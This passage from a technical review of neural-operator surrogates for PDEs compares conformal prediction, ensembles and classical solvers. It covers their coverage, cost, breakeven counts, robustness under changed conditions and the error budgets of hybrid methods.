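The guarantee still holds if the cases shift between training and calibration, but not if they shift between calibration and use. Gopakumar and colleagues (2024), for example, obtained valid bands for a network in a physical setting it had not been trained on. The user has to solve new cases in that setting and recalibrate, and the band may then be much wider.

When new solutions are not available, one option is weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the user must know or estimate how much more common each input has become. Weighting can't help if the new inputs lie outside the calibration range. For example, if b ranged from 0 to 1 in calibration and now ranges from 1 to 2, no calibration case resembles the new loads.

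A simple check on the inputs may at least give a warning. In a Darcy test, Ibrahim and colleagues widened the range of permeabilities from 3–12 to 1–1,000. One version of their method sent every shifted input to the full network, and coverage was still zero. But a measure of how much each input varies from point to point was at least 4.8 for the shifted inputs and at most 0.78 in the calibration set, so a range check would have flagged every shifted input.

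### Deep ensembles and Bayesian networks

Before users applied conformal methods to neural operators, they mostly estimated errors from the spread of several predictions. In a deep ensemble, these predictions come from networks trained separately from different random starting weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and so over its predictions. Computing these distributions exactly is impractical for large networks. Monte Carlo dropout, a common approximation, repeats each prediction with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off.

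*Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) notes that none of these methods guarantees coverage for a finite number of cases. The spread measures how much the predictions disagree, and networks with a common flaw may agree on a wrong answer. Five surrogates that all ignore waves above frequency 12 give the same prediction for the load described above, so their spread is zero whatever b is. Training on a wrong equation can have the same effect. In *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) explain that training on an incomplete equation biases an operator toward its solutions. Every member of an ensemble trained this way would share the bias. The posterior variance of a Gaussian-process solver also depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

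Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, compared the approaches on a heat-conduction problem, using FNOs with 33.7 million parameters and 800 training solutions. The target was 90%:

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Network runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, ± 2 standard deviations | 77% | 0.021 | 50 |
| Ensemble of five, ± 2 standard deviations | 52% | 0.013 | 5 |
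| Conformal, constant width | 89% | 0.019 | 1 |
| Conformal, scaled by dropout spread | 89% | 0.019 | 50 |

If the errors were Gaussian with the stated standard deviation, the first two bands would cover 95%. The dropout bands were slightly wider on average than the conformal ones but covered less, so much of their extra width must have been where the errors were small.

This is one small test, with 100 cases on a 32 × 32 grid. Chin also pools the errors at all grid points as if they were exchangeable, although errors within one solution are related. The coverage is therefore an average over points and cases, and some solutions may lie mostly outside their bands. *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (2026) avoids this assumption by treating each input function, with all its output values, as one calibration unit.

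Spread and calibration work well together because the spread can set the shape of the band while the held-out cases set its scale. *Conformalized-DeepONet* (Moya, Mollaali and colleagues, 2024) calibrates Bayesian versions of DeepONet this way. Calibration also corrects networks trained to predict the error directly. On a two-dimensional Poisson problem in *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (2025), such a network's bands contained 69% of the true values before calibration and 91% afterward.

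However, the calibrated band is only as informative as the spread. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction* warns that a useless error estimate leads to very wide bands. In the extreme case of the five surrogates that ignore high frequencies, the spread is zero where the error is not, so no finite multiple of the spread would cover the solution.

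## Measured accuracy and cost against classical solvers

Calibrated error bars show how accurate a surrogate is, but not whether a classical solver could match that accuracy in the same time. Some reported speedups come from comparing a network with a weak solver, or with one running at much higher accuracy than the network reaches. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) instead compares neural operators with strong solvers at equal accuracy. The comparison favors the networks because it leaves out the time for training and generating data.

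They use a modified FNO on three problems:

| Problem | Classical method | Arithmetic at equal error | Time at equal, moderate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow in two dimensions | Finite elements with multigrid | Solver needs far less | Network slightly faster on a CPU, with a further tenfold gain on a GPU |
| Navier–Stokes flow in two dimensions | Spectral method with small time steps | No clear advantage for the network | Network about 10 times faster |
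| Air pressure on the surface of a car | OpenFOAM, a widely used finite-volume code | Network needs less than the finest mesh, more than the coarsest | Network faster |

The networks save time for a different reason in each case. For Darcy flow, the network's operations run efficiently on modern hardware. The GPU comparison is uneven, though, because the solver ran on a single CPU core. For Navier–Stokes, one network step covers a unit of time that takes the solver 128 steps on a 64 × 64 grid. For the car, the network predicts only the surface pressure, while OpenFOAM computes the surrounding air flow in up to 22 million cells.

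The car problem is the best case for the networks, with an average error of 12% to 13.5%. OpenFOAM took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores to reach 12.1%, and 15 minutes on 32 cores to reach 18.2%. These errors are not strictly comparable, because the networks were measured against a public dataset and OpenFOAM against its own longest runs. The networks also did much worse on some cars than on average. Huang and Stuart note that a surface prediction alone has no readily available PDE residual to check.

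### Why classical solvers reach smaller errors

At higher accuracy, the classical solvers do better on all three problems because refining the grid keeps reducing their error, while the networks' errors level off. For Darcy flow, going from 1,000 to 8,000 training solutions reduced the network's error from 0.92% to 0.49%. The first doubling removed 26% of the error and the last only 12%. Even at the average rate of improvement, a further tenfold reduction would take about 17 million training solutions. A larger network with about 18 times as many learned multipliers reduced the error only from 0.49% to 0.47%.

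Users can reduce a classical solver's error by refining the discretization, but this takes more computation. At the measured convergence rates, reducing the error tenfold takes about 66 times as much arithmetic for the Darcy solver, which converges slowly because the permeability jumps, and roughly six times as much for the spectral solver.

Part of the explanation may be spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slow waves before fast ones. In *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, Duraisamy (2026) trained a network on a sum of four sine waves of equal height. The network needed 158 times as many training steps to learn the wave with frequency 15 as the one with frequency 1. According to the theory of very wide networks, the number of steps grows roughly as the square of the frequency, and widening the network generally doesn't change that rate. Huang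 and Stuart could not tell whether limited resolution or imperfect training caused the plateau in their tests.

Training on coarse data adds an error that no network can remove, because different fine-scale states can have the same values at the grid points, like the two inputs that agreed at eight points. Minimizing the mean squared error then pushes the network toward predicting the average of their outcomes, which smooths out fine detail. Duraisamy therefore expects surrogates to do best on diffusion, steady elliptic problems and short forecasts from smooth states, where fine-scale waves matter less.

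### How many solves pay for the training

Few users can ignore the time spent on training. In *Breakeven complexity*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) count the solves a user must need before a network saves time overall:

N* = B / (C − c).

Here B is the time spent on generating data and training, c is the time the network takes per solve, and C is the time of the cheapest classical run with the same error. If c is at least C, the network never breaks even. Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of method on the same type of GPU. For a factorized FNO, a more economical version of the FNO, they found:

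| Problem | Full-accuracy solver, time per solve | Budget B | Network error | Solves to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 0.044 s | 1,000 s | 0.73% | 32,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | 0.044 s | 64,000 s | 0.14% | 1.6 million |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.067 s | 64,000 s | 0.18% | 7.3 million |
| Gray–Scott (reacting chemicals) | 0.48 s | 64,000 s | 3.9% | 396,000 |
| BreakFlow (flow past several obstacles) | 137 s | 420,000 s | 11.2% | 3,100 |

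The breakeven counts for the first four rows are large because the solver is fast. In the 1,000 seconds spent on the first network, the solver could have produced about 23,000 solutions at full accuracy. Reducing the network's error about fivefold took 64 times the budget and raised the breakeven count 51-fold.

Pretraining can greatly reduce both a surrogate's error and the number of solves it needs to break even. On Gray–Scott with a budget of 1,000 seconds, a small model pretrained on other fluid problems had an error of 0.75% and broke even after 2,600 solves, compared with 34% and 34,000 solves for the factorized FNO. These break-even counts leave out the time spent on pretraining and on searching for good training settings, so the full counts are higher.

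The breakeven count falls as problems get harder. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the factorized FNO never broke even in one dimension, but it did after 7.3 million solves in two dimensions and 94,000 in three. Zhang and colleagues find this encouraging because hard problems are the ones people want surrogates for.

The optimism is justified for computing time but less so for accuracy. On BreakFlow, the breakeven count fell from 8,800 for the slowest flows to 2,500 for the fastest, but the error rose from 0.4% to 28%. A breakeven count is irrelevant to a user who needs 1% error and can't get it from the network. The BreakFlow counts are also rough, because the errors were not matched exactly. Between two budgets, the network's error fell from 14.3% to 13.6%, but the time saved per solve also fell, from 117 to 107 seconds. With exact matching, a more accurate network could not save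 less time.

### A finite-difference scheme trained like a network

If the user knows the form of the equation, a classical scheme can also learn from data. In *Numerical PDE Solvers Outperform Neural PDE Solvers*, Chatain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2025) write a finite-difference scheme as a convolutional network called DeepFDM. Its trainable weights are the equation's unknown coefficients at the grid points, such as local conductivity or flow speed. One model covers diffusion, transport, reaction and Burgers-type terms, and training determines which are active.

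DeepFDM's mean squared errors were 10 to 100 times smaller than those of FNOs and two other network types, so its typical errors were about 3 to 10 times smaller. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer passes through the training data and 5 to 50 times fewer parameters. Its advantage remained when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

The comparison is uneven because DeepFDM starts with a list of possible terms and the networks do not. Chatain and colleagues also generated some of the data with their own scheme on a finer grid, which may favor DeepFDM. The result is still relevant to most surrogates in this field, because their users know the equation, but it is less relevant to systems whose equations are unknown.

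### Errors under changed conditions

In *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, Shikhman (2026) trained 750 models, 50 for each combination of three architectures and five equations, and then tested each model under conditions outside its training range. For each change in conditions, the table gives the model's worst error divided by its ordinary test error, averaged over the 50 models. CNO stands for convolutional neural operator.

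| Equation and change | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, different grid | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.05 |
| Poisson, slightly perturbed input | 11.2 | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| Poisson, new boundary conditions | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Schrödinger, nonlinearity outside the training range | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Black–Scholes, new type of option | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| Navier–Stokes, lower viscosity | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
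| Navier–Stokes, longer rollout | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The FNO had the smallest ordinary test error on all five equations, so someone choosing by that error would always pick it. For Poisson's equation it was also the most fragile, and changing the grid could multiply its error by 18. A finite-element user expects the error to shrink on a finer grid.

An inaccurate surrogate can still have a low ratio. One that always returned zero, for example, would have a ratio of exactly 1. The CNO barely changed on Poisson's equation but had the largest ordinary error there. The training sets were small, with 128 to 512 examples, so larger ones might give different ratios.

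Shikhman explains the rollout errors with a bound. If one network step is wrong by at most ε and amplifies differences by at most a factor L, then the error after m steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(m−1)).

For ε = 0.001 and 30 steps, the error bound is 0.03 if L is 1, 0.16 if L is 1.1 and 383 if L is 1.5. Even when the one-step error is small, we therefore need to know L to bound the error of a long forecast.

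### Two views of the gap

Nooraiepour and colleagues argue that the main criterion for choosing a method should be whether it is deductive or inductive, not how fast it is. The best argument for this is that a classical bound also covers inputs nobody has tested. The stress tests support this argument, because ordinary test errors did not reveal the FNO's fragility. Classical schemes can also conserve mass or keep concentrations positive by design, whereas a network may do so only on the inputs someone has checked.

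Köhler (2026) argues in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* that neural surrogates and classical solvers are more alike than different. A convolutional layer without an activation function is a finite-difference formula with learned weights. An FNO layer multiplies Fourier modes by learned numbers, while a spectral method derives those numbers from the equation. U-Nets resemble multigrid solvers because both work at several resolutions. One can therefore analyze the errors of surrogates and solvers mode by mode. Köhler also reports that a network can be more accurate than the solver that generated its training data.

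The heat equation shows how this can happen. Take Δt/Δx² = 1/2 and an implicit scheme, which evaluates the spatial derivatives at the end of each time step. Then fit a three-point formula, with symmetric weights that add up to one, to the scheme's output for a single wave eight cells long. The fractions of each wave that remain after one step are:

| Wavelength | Exact solution | Implicit scheme | Fitted formula |
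|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cells (training) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 4 cells | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 2 cells | 0.01 | 0.33 | −0.55 |

On the four-cell wave, the fitted formula is about three times as accurate as the scheme it learned from, because its form happens to offset part of the scheme's error. It is less accurate than the scheme on the two-cell wave, where it reverses the wave's sign.

The example supports both views. Classical analysis gives the fitted formula's error on every wave, as Köhler argues. But the weights depend on the training wave, and refining the training solver would not make the formula right for the other two, as Nooraiepour and colleagues would expect. The analysis is harder for real networks because their activation functions mix waves, and Köhler restricts it to periodic problems on uniform grids.

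The measurements suggest that errors arise in similar ways in neural surrogates and classical solvers, but that the two differ in whether the user can control those errors. Shikhman's rollout bound has the same form as Lax and Richtmyer's argument, but in theirs the error per step shrinks with the time step, while a trained network's error per step, ε, is fixed and usually unknown. Duraisamy also analyzes errors by frequency and reaches conclusions closer to those of Nooraiepour and colleagues.

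Even so, the deductive–inductive distinction seems too coarse to be the main criterion. We could not have predicted from it that lower viscosity would barely affect the Navier–Stokes networks while a new type of option would multiply the CNO's error by 12. It is also little use for the car, where the classical code relies on a turbulence model and no usable bound is available. If a 12% error is acceptable there, it is reasonable to choose by speed. If the user needs an error well below what the networks have reached, or expects inputs unlike the training data, the lack of a bound should matter more.

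### Error budgets for hybrid methods

Hybrid methods combine a classical discretization with a neural network. Nooraiepour and colleagues divide the error of these methods into a discretization part, a network part and a part that comes from coupling the two. They use the term "structure inheritance problem" for the question of which classical guarantees still hold after the coupling. The answer depends on what the network is allowed to change.

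If the surrogate supplies only a starting guess and the solver then runs to convergence, the classical error bound still holds, as with the Newton solvers described earlier. Huang and Stuart suggest such combinations for users who need high accuracy.

A scheme that gets its coefficients from a neural network can be stable but inaccurate. DeepFDM keeps its coefficients within fixed limits, so its scheme is stable whatever values it learns. But suppose it learns a conductivity of 1.01 for the heat equation when the true value is 1. Starting from sin(πx), the temperature at time 0.1 is then about 1% too low, however fine the grid. Chatain and colleagues show that the data match their scheme with the true coefficients up to an error that shrinks with the cell width. They expect training to recover nearly the right coefficients, but do not prove a bound on the trained model's error.

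Similarly, if a network predicts the flow between neighboring cells, and the code subtracts from one cell exactly what it adds to the next, total mass is conserved even when the predicted flows are wrong.

A network that adds a correction to the solution after every step can make a stable solver unstable. Suppose the solver never amplifies the difference between two solutions, and the correction changes by up to 5% of any change in its input. Together they can amplify the difference by up to a factor of 1.05 per step, which compounds to about 130 over 100 steps and 10²¹ over 1,000. If the 5% stays the same, smaller time steps make this bound worse because more of them are needed to cover the same time.

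Scaling the correction with the time step avoids this. Suppose the network supplies a missing term in the equation, such as the effect of eddies too small for the grid, and the code multiplies its output by Δt. Let m limit how strongly that output responds to changes in its input. If the solver itself never amplifies differences, the error at time T is at most

e^(mT) · T · (τ + η),

where τ is the solver's error per unit of time and η is the network's largest error on the states that occur. Refining the grid and the time step reduces τ. It does not reduce η, and the factor e^(mT) is the price of the coupling. With m = 1, T = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound never falls below 0.027. To use it at all, the user needs a limit on η over every state the simulation may reach, and a test set cannot guarantee one.
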